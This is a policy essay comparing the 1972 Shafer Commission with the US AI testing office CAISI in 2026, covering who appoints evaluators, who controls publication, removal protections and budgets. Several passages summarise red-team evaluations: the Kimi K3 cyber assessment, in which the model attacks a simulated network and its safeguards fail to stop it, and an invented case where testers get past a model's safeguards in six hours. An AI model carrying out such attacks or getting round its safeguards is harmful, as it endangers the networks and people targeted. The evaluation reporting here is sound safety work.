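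The members also controlled their staff. Bonnie recalled in *America's Drug Policy* that they elected the executive director, Michael Sonnenreich, even though the White House was then running drug policy. Sonnenreich had worked with the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, the federal agency that enforced the drug laws, and had helped draft the 1970 act. According to CounterPunch, he was a Democrat whom the Justice Department had kept on after Nixon's election. An administration looking for someone loyal to the existing law might well have picked him. His role probably depended more on whom he worked for than on his earlier beliefs.

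The four members Congress appointed may have made it harder for Shafer to bury the research. Two of them were senators who disagreed with the president, could see the same evidence as Shafer and could easily get a reporter's attention. A chairman who wants unanimity under those conditions can't move very far from the evidence. The congressional members' votes were not needed, since all nine of Nixon's appointees agreed on ending criminal penalties for private users. They also didn't pull the commission in one direction, since the two senators wanted looser rules and the two representatives wanted stricter ones.

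The members also had their own reputations to protect. Most had careers in medicine, universities or law that did not depend on Nixon. A professor of medicine who signed a report treating cannabis and heroin as much the same would have had to face his colleagues afterward. The commission was temporary, so no member depended on Nixon for reappointment. At their September meeting, Shafer and Nixon discussed the recent reputation of national commissions, including the one on campus unrest that William Scranton, another former governor of Pennsylvania, had chaired the year before. When people already suspect a body of being a political device, its members have some reason to prove them wrong.

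A less flattering explanation is that the question was fairly easy. Britain's Wootton Report of 1968 and Canada's Le Dain Commission in the early 1970s also recommended milder treatment of cannabis users. Governments appointed both panels under rules unlike those of the 1970 act. If three panels chosen in different ways looked at similar evidence and moved in a similar direction, the evidence may have mattered more than how the panels were chosen.

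These explanations are compatible, and the 1972 case cannot show how much each contributed because the commission had all of the features. Separating their effects would require comparing it with otherwise similar commissions that each lacked one feature, such as the research budget or the congressional seats.

The Shafer Commission also attracts attention because it disagreed with the president, which makes it a poor sample of commissions in general. Suppose that 18 of 20 presidential commissions tell the president what he hopes to hear. Historians and campaigners will write mostly about the other two, and anyone who learns about commissions from those accounts will conclude that appointment hardly matters, although it may have shaped the other 18. The Shafer Commission shows that a body chosen mainly by the executive can be independent, but not how often such bodies will be.

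### Choosing the people who test AI models

The White House has final say over who runs the American testing office. In April 2026 it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of what was then CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some members of Congress have considered moving the office from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and a finding of danger could delay a product. Moving the office would change which secretary's priorities influence the choice of director, but the executive branch would still make that choice. A department that wants to use AI in weapons also has its own reasons to dislike some findings.

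Britain shows that evaluators with close government ties can still be useful critics. Transformer reports that the interim director who took over UK AISI in September 2025 had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Yet in the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the developers credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is evidence that the institute is competent and willing to find fault. But its findings mainly embarrassed the developers, and a finding that embarrassed the prime minister would be a much better test of its independence from the government.

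A testing office with a single director is also easier to control than a commission. Suppose the White House can tell whether a candidate will prove reliable four times out of five. If it appoints one director, it has an 80% chance of getting a reliable one. If it appoints nine people, and its mistakes about them are unrelated, the chance that all nine prove reliable is 0.8 multiplied by itself nine times, or about 13%. It will probably still have a majority. But somebody on the panel is likely to object, and the footnote to the 1972 recommendations shows how an objection can get into print. (In practice the mistakes would not be unrelated, since people on a panel influence one another, but the general point survives.)

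Congress could place a board over the testing office and divide the appointments as it did for the Shafer Commission in 1970. The board would not run tests, but it would see the results and could say publicly if a director misrepresented them. Members from different parties, appointed by different people, would be hard to silence together. However, party loyalists may fill the seats, and thirteen members who know little about AI would provide little oversight.

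The US Constitution also limits how Congress and the president can split appointments. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot appoint officials who exercise significant executive power. Congress can therefore choose some members of a body that studies and advises, like the Shafer Commission, but probably not members of one that can block the release of an AI model.

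A scientific academy could also choose the evaluators. The National Academy of Sciences, a private institution with a congressional charter, elects its own members and appoints committees to answer questions from the government. These committees would be well placed to judge whether a test was sound, but they would struggle to do the testing themselves, because their members mostly serve part-time and a developer may replace a model before a committee has finished testing it.

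A body that serves the legislature could employ permanent testers. Congress already has an audit office, the Government Accountability Office, and the way its head is chosen is a sensible compromise. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, and the president appoints one with the Senate's consent. If Congress used the same method for an AI testing office, the president would keep the final choice, but the commission would have ruled out the worst candidates. Evaluators who work for a legislature may go easy on its leaders. They would also need access to unreleased models, which developers currently give to CAISI under voluntary agreements and might not give to an office of Congress.

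### Evaluators outside the government

Governments could instead let private organizations do the testing and only supervise them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes this, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One, *Loper Bright*, ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Another, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

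Under the proposal, a federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards and accredit auditing firms that met them. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit.

The most valuable part of the plan is that the clearinghouse assigns the auditors. Suppose there are three accredited firms, one of which finds serious faults in 30% of the models it tests while the others find them in 5%. If developers choose their own auditors, the strict firm will soon run out of clients, and the other two will learn to stay lenient. If the clearinghouse assigns the work in rotation, the strict firm gets a third of it however many faults it finds. The memo compares its system with financial auditing, in which an independent board accredits the firms that check public companies' books. The memo's plan is stronger on assignment, since public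 companies still choose their auditors.

The Federation of American Scientists overstates the need somewhat when it says that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they select, because CAISI and UK AISI both test models. The larger weakness of the clearinghouse proposal is that developers could decline to take part, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decline. The clearinghouse would also need a director. If the president appoints that person, evaluators would still depend on a presidential appointee, but the problem would be milder because a hostile director would have to strip evaluation firms of their accreditation one at a time, and each firm could protest.

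The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies more on compulsion. According to Transformer, the bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" to audit models. Frontier developers would be required to have a licensed auditor, although they could ignore its recommendations. But a license only establishes that an auditor is qualified. If developers can choose among licensed auditors, the strict firm in the example above would still lose its clients. A law that combined compulsory audits with neutral assignment would be better than either proposal alone.

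AI companies could also create their own standards body. It could easily find people who understand the models, and it could revise its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But if the companies chose its board and funded it, they would have the same power over its evaluators that critics fear a president has over a government panel, and they would also have a direct financial interest in the results.

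Private evaluators can depend on developers even when someone else assigns the work and handles the money. A developer offended by an evaluator may provide its next model with safeguards removed late, or not at all. Job prospects can also influence evaluators, because people who know how to test frontier models often come from the companies that build them and may hope to return. Government offices have the same problem. Paul Christiano, who according to Transformer leads CAISI's work on AI safety, used to work on alignment at OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such a background would leave few people able to do the work. It seems better to publish these ties and keep evaluators from testing models made by their former employers or those companies' direct rivals.

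Dependence on companies is worse than dependence on the executive for some findings and better for others. A developer will almost never welcome a finding that its model is too dangerous to sell. A government will often be indifferent or even grateful, and will mind mainly when it has promoted the model, bought it or built a policy around it. For most tests, evaluators appointed by the executive are therefore probably safer than evaluators chosen and paid by developers. But when the government badly wants a model to succeed, it would help to have a second group of evaluators, selected by neither the executive nor the developer, with enough access to repeat the official tests.

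## Who decides whether findings are published

Even well-chosen government evaluators can warn only the people who get to read their reports. A testing body has the right to investigate if it can pick a subject, gather evidence and finish the work without asking permission, and the right to publish if it can release a finding without permission from anyone the finding might embarrass. Many testers have only one of these rights. University researchers may publish what they like about an AI model, but they can usually test only the version on sale, which refuses some requests. A government office may get a version without those refusals but need a minister's approval before telling anyone about an alarming finding.

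Officials who fear embarrassment gain more from controlling publication than from controlling investigation. If they block a test, they must do so before they know the result, and they may lose a finding they would have liked. If they control publication, they can read the reports from ten tests and withhold only the two embarrassing ones.

### Why Nixon could not withhold the cannabis report

Congress protected the Shafer Commission's right to publish by having it report to Congress as well as the president. Shafer addressed the covering letter printed with the report to the president, the president of the Senate and the Speaker of the House. If Nixon had withheld his copy, Congress would still have had its own. Democrats controlled both chambers, and four members of Congress had sat on the commission.

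Nixon would have had more choices if the law had required a report to the president alone. John Ehrlichman already thought the report was lousy, and the presidential election was less than eight months away. The White House could have asked for revisions or held the report until after the election, and reporters would have had to rely on a leak. As it was, Nixon could accept the report, reject it or ignore it. He rejected it two days after the date on Shafer's letter.

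This arrangement protected only a finished report, so it did not stop Nixon from telling Shafer in September 1971 what he wanted left out. It also depended on the report containing no secrets, because a document sent to 535 members of Congress is public in practice only if it is unclassified.

### The order of June 2026

No such law applied to CAISI. On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The Journal attributed the pause to national security, as officials increasingly feared that people could misuse advanced models,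 including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. On the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said less, telling the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" with many agencies contributing.

The Journal's sources also described a turf dispute. Some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal counted the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials who have just gained control of a subject have an ordinary bureaucratic reason to want a rival office to stop publishing on it.

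The pause applied only to publication. In July, two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump had signed on June 2, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using any of this as a mandatory licensing scheme.

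The order does not make clear who decides whether to share the results. It calls for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate," and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took this to mean that the director decides when to share. But the earlier sentence uses "determine" only for the threshold for a covered model, so the director probably sets that threshold and nobody in particular controls sharing. The difference may matter little in practice, since the NSA would have strong influence over anything released from a classified process it helped to run. On either reading, the order does not list Congress or the public among those who may receive the assessments.

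The executive order also can't explain the whole pause. It deals with cyber capabilities, while CAISI tests for other dangers too, including biological and chemical weapons. The order does not name CAISI or forbid anyone to publish. The center could have kept publishing reports while its most sensitive results went through a classified process.

### What the order stopped

CAISI continued to publish. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated July 8, covers the Chinese model's capabilities, safeguards and security. On July 23, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. An Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November therefore overstated the case in reporting that the center "has stopped publishing its research."

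*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is hard to reconcile with the national security reason for the pause. It describes two main exercises. In one, testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target. The most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the other exercise, the model had to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5.

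Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They noted that the practice network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of this.

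About six weeks after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, it published a finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out a cyberattack unaided. Moonshot was due to release the model's weights, the files needed to run it, within four days. If fear of helping attackers justified silence about anything, it justified silence about a model that anyone could soon download and whose safeguards did not work. The best counterargument is that Kimi K3 was weaker than models already on sale, so attackers learned little from the assessment. The assessment also suited the administration, because it showed American models well ahead.

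The model assessments on NIST's list dated after the order all seem to concern Chinese models. The text on Kimi K3 refers to American models only as an unnamed group with average scores. The order therefore probably stopped separate public reports on American models, perhaps after a short general hold. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start or cleared each report individually. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they know of the order only through unnamed sources.

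Telling CAISI to stop publishing may have kept less from the public than the headlines suggested, because the center already had little right to publish on American models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about the tests. The American and British institutes did publish joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, under President Biden, but under Trump the center's best-known assessments were of Chinese models. The center had been expected to turn from safety toward speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it went on testing and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

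CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyber capabilities, so it also lacks results on Chinese censorship. CAISI had earlier reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The K3 testers described their work as preliminary and wrote that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a selection of cyber tests, which could explain the omission. It is also hard to see why this administration would hide evidence of Chinese censorship, since its 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to look for it.

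No public evidence shows that the order of June 2026 was a reaction to an unwelcome finding, and the grounds for suspecting it are circumstantial. The White House had removed the center's new director in April, and in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with three companies. These actions show that the administration was willing to interfere with the center, but not that the center had found anything unwelcome. The Journal's sources gave two other motives, fear of misuse and a dispute over jurisdiction. Either would be enough to explain the order, though it was still suppression for as long as it applied.

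Holding back reports can do damage even if nobody means to hide anything. By early July, the Commerce Department had blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, according to Transformer, but its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president. Without a published report, nobody outside the government can tell whether the tests supported the block or the officials who then pressed to reopen access.

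### Two letters and a secret framework

Members of both parties objected to the pause. Budd wrote on June 26 to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. His argument was mainly about competition with China. He wrote that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked only that officials allow publication "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), makes the demand sound firmer than it is in the letter.

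Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 to ask for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained about the missing censorship results and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He requested answers by September 1.

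Khanna quoted the Kimi K3 assessment's statement about failed safeguards and asked Lutnick how the department would respond. He could do that only because the testers had published it. Neither he nor Budd had a legal right to see CAISI's unpublished reports, so they had to ask the officials responsible for the pause, or their colleagues, to explain it. In November, the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. By then Sean Cairncross, one of the officials behind the order, was leaving. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reported his departure on November 19.

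The administration has also withheld the rules for the new tests. The executive order called for a voluntary testing framework within 60 days, and the White House said it had met the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large AI companies got to read it but open-source developers were mostly left out. Groups on the left and the right called for the framework's release.

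Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Its lawsuit against several agencies was public by September 3 (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The act was always likely to be a weak tool for this purpose because it exempts classified material, trade secrets and much of the government's internal discussion, which cover most of what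 an AI testing office writes down.

Keeping a framework's rules secret makes findings harder to use. If the standard for safeguards is secret, officials can describe almost any result as a pass, and nobody outside can contradict them. There may be good reasons to hide the individual test questions, but those reasons do not apply to the pass mark or to who decides.

### The case for secrecy

Some findings would help attackers even without step-by-step instructions. A report that a certain trick gets past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the model, and may remain useful forever if the weights are public, since nobody can recall them. Even a score can help, by showing a criminal group with little money which downloadable model the government's experts found most capable. Publishing test questions also spoils the tests, because developers may train on them,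 deliberately or by accident, and later scores will then measure memorization rather than capability. UK AISI and CAISI used some private tests on Kimi K3 and should keep them private.

Secrecy may also have to cover harmless results. Suppose CAISI publishes fairly reassuring reports on nine models and nothing on a tenth that everyone knows it has tested. Attackers will guess that the tenth is the most useful to them. The only way to avoid giving them this clue is to treat all ten alike, which is the best argument for pausing every report instead of only the alarming ones. This argument is worth taking seriously even for someone who distrusts the administration's motives.

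Publication could also discourage developers from giving CAISI their unreleased models, which they do voluntarily. A public report on a model due out next month would show competitors what it can do, and a bad report might ruin the launch. The executive order therefore promises to protect developers' intellectual property and limit what the government may use or disclose. If developers stop submitting models because reports are published, neither the public nor the developer will learn of faults that CAISI would have found, and the developer may not fix them. A confidential report that leads to a fix is better than no report.

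These are strong reasons to keep some things secret for some time, but they do not justify withholding findings about what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covered a version of the model whose misuse American officials feared, and described it as "a step up over previous frontier models." The institute has also published cyber results on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and in July it announced plans to test Kimi K3 on the same basis. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to give it models. Most attackers can also try a released model themselves, while a hospital or a small business has no similar way to learn what it must now defend against.

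Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a target for attackers. More fundamentally, security concerns may justify withholding some findings, but they don't justify leaving that decision to officials whom the findings would embarrass. Those officials will find it easy to believe that an embarrassing report is also dangerous.

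### Handling a finding about cyberattacks

An invented example shows how the possible remedies differ. On March 1, American evaluators finish testing a model that its developer plans to release on March 31. Starting from one office computer, the model took over a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts, without human help. This is realistic, since the two best models that UK AISI and CAISI had tried on their simulated corporate network completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers got past the model's safeguards in six hours, using a trick that also works on two of the company's older models. The health secretary has just announced that public hospitals will use the new model for their paperwork, and she would much prefer to keep the result secret.

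One remedy is a public summary with a classified annex. The summary would report the seven takeovers and the six hours, while the annex would describe the trick and the software flaws that the model exploited. This would warn hospitals while giving attackers little they could use. The Kimi K3 assessment is already close to such a summary. But an official can do a great deal of harm by editing the summary down to a sentence like "The model shows improved performance on cybersecurity tasks", which is true but would not worry a hospital manager. The evaluators should therefore write and sign the summary, and anyone who wants to remove a sentence on security grounds should have to give a written reason that an inspector outside the department can review.

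Summaries can also be inaccurate even when no one interferes. The Shafer Commission's main report made stronger claims about physical dependence than its technical appendix did, which anyone can see because both volumes are public. If the appendix had been classified, those claims would have gone unchallenged. A classified annex needs at least a few readers who did not write it and do not work for the people who did.

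Another remedy is automatic release after a delay. If the law sets 90 days, the hospital report comes out on May 30 unless a senior official signs an extension and gives reasons. Security researchers already work this way. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. The delay gives the developer time to block the trick, and the health secretary can no longer keep the report unpublished by doing nothing. Since the same delay would apply to every report, attackers would learn nothing from it, which answers the best argument for a general pause.

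The drawback is that the model would be on sale for 60 days before hospitals heard about the finding. Publishing the summary before the technical details would help, and evaluators should be able to warn hospitals privately at once. A delay doesn't help when a model's weights are public, because no one can fix the copies people have already downloaded. In that case, the trick should stay in the annex indefinitely. Extensions also need a limit, or a secretary could still suppress a finding by extending the delay every 90 days.

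Joint publication with a foreign institute would also make suppression harder, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. If UK AISI had run the hospital test with its American counterpart, it would have its own copy of the results and would not be bound by an order from Washington to keep quiet. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the two can publish together even while one of them is supposedly under orders to stop. But that assessment concerned a Chinese model and embarrassed neither government, whereas the hospital report would be about an American model that an American secretary had promoted. A British prime minister who wanted a trade agreement that month might ask the institute to wait, and the institute, which now belongs to the Cabinet Office, would find it hard to refuse. It might also lack the right to publish if its access came from an agreement with the developer or its evidence included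 American secrets.

Mandatory reports to congressional committees come closest to the 1970 arrangement. The evaluators would send the full hospital report, including the annex, to named committees within, say, two weeks. It would have to go to the senior members of both parties, because a chairman who supports the president might otherwise leave it unread. It would also have to go directly from the evaluators, as Shafer's report did, because a secretary who receives it first can delay it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill that would write the testing center into law, falls well short of this because it would only permit publication.

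Members could not simply read the annex aloud, although the Constitution protects them more than most people. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court held the next year that he could not be prosecuted for it. Few members would want to go that far, and they would seldom need to. They could summon the health secretary to a closed hearing, ask whether she knew about the seven takeovers, and threaten to cut funding for her hospital program if she had no answer.

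Reports to Congress leave the public waiting, so they work best with a signed summary and a fixed delay. Neither reveals the trick, and a developer that knows the rules beforehand has less reason to feel betrayed when they apply to its own model. In the example, members of both parties would know about the hospital network by mid-March, two weeks before the model went on sale, and everyone else by May 30.

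## Removal, reporting lines and budgets

Even when a report goes straight to Congress, a director must be willing to sign it. In the hospital example, the law might give the director two weeks to send her finding to both parties. If the health secretary can have her dismissed in the third week, she may decide, without being told to, that seven takeovers in ten attempts is a preliminary result that needs another month of testing. Evaluators therefore need reasonably secure jobs and funding as well as the right to publish.

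### Why the Shafer Commission was hard to punish

By late March 1972, threats could have little effect on the Shafer Commission because it had little left to lose. It had delivered its cannabis report and would dissolve soon after its next one, and most of its members had careers that did not depend on Nixon.

Nixon could probably have dismissed his nine appointees. The 1970 law has no rule about removing them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that American courts have long treated the power to appoint an official as including the power to remove him unless a statute provides otherwise. But Nixon kept all nine. The report was already in print, and dismissals would have kept it in the newspapers during an election year. Congress controlled the commission's money and seems to have raised its spending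 limit.

A standing office is in a much weaker position because it always has another report to write. Suppose a director expects to publish 30 reports over five years, one of which would infuriate the president. Publishing that one as written would put the other 29 at risk. A conscientious director might soften it to protect the rest and feel that she had acted responsibly, but the public would lose the report it most needed.

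A temporary commission would not suit AI testing, however, because it could not test models released after it disbanded. A better compromise is a permanent office whose director serves a single fixed term. Like Shafer's members, the director could not hope for reappointment, but the staff and equipment would remain to test new models.

### CAISI's directors in 2026

CAISI had no such arrangement. In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as its head. Accounts differ on how he left. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall instead. But Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns after he had started, and attributes this partly to the administration's dislike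 of Anthropic.

The administration's dislike of Anthropic is probably a better explanation than concern about a tie to a company whose models the center tests. That concern is legitimate, but Paul Christiano, who led the center's safety work, had come from OpenAI, so the administration did not generally treat such ties as disqualifying.

Removing Burns showed the next director how quickly the White House could end his own appointment. It was not punishment for a finding, since Burns had no time to make one.

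Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Quartz (2026) reported that he resigned on July 20, after about three months, and that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House gave a reason. He had run the center through the order to stop publishing and the dispute over Anthropic's models, but there is no public evidence that he left in protest.

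The department promised a new director within weeks and named Arvind Raman as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become head of NIST only in June. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the vacancy came at a delicate moment for federal technology policy. Raman was still acting director in November.

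An acting director is in a weaker position to refuse an instruction than a permanent one, even if he is just as honest, because replacing him does not look like a dismissal. Raman also had to run the rest of NIST.

### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the president's staff made AI decisions.

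A senior Commerce official told The Information that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, around April. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, he and other officials told it to stop publishing.

By November the center's officials had gone through another change, or perhaps a milder version of the same one. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The center still formally belongs to NIST, so a committee that wants to know who changed a report would start by questioning people at Commerce. It might learn little from them, because a spoken request from the White House leaves few records.

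Critics told the Associated Press that the center might alter or tone down its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others defended the change, arguing that officials who work near the president may gain prominence and perhaps money.

Some evidence supports this defense. While CAISI reported through NIST and Commerce, it had little say in the government's most important decisions about AI models. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's blocked model could do, and he held technical meetings with the company. But according to Transformer, it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles who pressed Commerce to reopen access. UK AISI, which has long had close ties to the prime minister, appears to have more influence across its government and works with regulators and the national cybersecurity agency.

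Suppose an AI evaluation office outside the White House produces ten candid findings a year, and two reach decision-makers in time to matter. After the office moves into the White House, eight reach them in time, but the director softens the other two because they would embarrass the president. Most decisions about AI would improve. But if the two softened findings concern a model the president has promoted, the government would lose the warnings it was least likely to get from anyone else.

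A testing office can have access to the president's staff without being under their control. Its director could have the right to brief them and attend their meetings, while someone else set her pay and nobody in the White House could edit her reports. The arrangement Reuters describes goes beyond access because the three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

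The hope for more money is easy to understand. ABC News puts funding for CAISSI, the American center, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In July, Transformer put CAISSI's funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much.

The two accounts differ because Transformer added half of a loan to the center's appropriation, while the Associated Press seems to have left the loan out. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. The center also obtained a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is 8.6 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million, so both ratios are about right. The $10 million figure is better for comparing regular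 funding, and the $15 million figure is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend this year. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

The loan matters more than the total budget for judging the center's independence. It supplied about a third of the center's money for the year, and a board within the executive branch decides which agencies get such loans. Regular appropriations come from Congress, but only for a year at a time. An administration that disliked the center's work could ask Congress to give it less money the next year without mentioning any of its findings.

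A small budget also makes retaliation easier to hide. An office with 200 testers can lose 20 and still do most of its work, but an office with 30 may have only two who understand biological weapons, and it could lose both in what looks like routine turnover. More money doesn't remove the danger, since a large office can become dependent on a generous minister. UK AISI has far more money than CAISSI, but the prime minister was still able to move it to another department in July.

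### When a president may dismiss an official

Most senior American officials serve "at will," meaning their superior may dismiss them for any reason or none. For some posts, Congress has tried to require a cause, usually by allowing dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Under such a rule, an accurate but embarrassing finding is not a ground for dismissal, and an official who loses her job over one can ask a court to enforce the rule.

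Calling a body independent does not give its members this protection. The Supreme Court made this clear in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), a case about the US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of 16 volunteer experts who rate medical services such as cancer screening. Insurers must fully cover the services it rates highly. A statute requires the members and their recommendations to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure." A group of employers argued that the members had so much power that the president should have appointed them with the Senate's consent.

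The court held, by six votes to three, that the task force's members were inferior officers, meaning officers supervised by someone below the president. The health secretary could appoint them, dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before these took effect. The majority read "independent" as a requirement that members use their own judgment, not as a limit on the secretary's power to remove them. Congress had restricted removal to "for cause" in other statutes but not in this one. Within two weeks of the decision, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. postponed the task force's next meeting.

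A law declaring CAISSI independent would probably give its director just as little protection from removal. Congress would have to state that protection explicitly, and in June 2026 the court made it doubtful that even explicit protection would hold for many posts.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for cause. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners. He told them that their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities" and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

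She lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it for him. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the same commission. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented, arguing that the majority had upset more than a century of practice and left the lower courts to work out how far the ruling went. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

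*Slaughter* does not settle whether the director of an AI evaluation body can be protected from removal. The majority accepted that not every office Congress creates holds executive power, and it declined to define the limits of that power. The Congressional Research Service draws three examples of executive power from the opinion: issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing private parties. CAISI does none of these. It tests models that developers submit voluntarily, so its director has a better claim to protection than a commissioner who can fine a company.

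Congress therefore has a better chance of protecting the director from removal if the center can only test and report. Letting the center also block the release of a dangerous model would give her executive power and probably make her removable at will.

It is uncertain whether courts would uphold limits on removing CAISSI's staff. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president, and an administration would argue that the president therefore controls everyone there. The Supreme Court has upheld some limits on removing inferior officers appointed by a department head, but the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* raises the question of whether those limits can survive. Ordinary testers may also have reason to worry. The ABA Journal reported that Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger found the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and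 noted that it made no exception for civil service protections.

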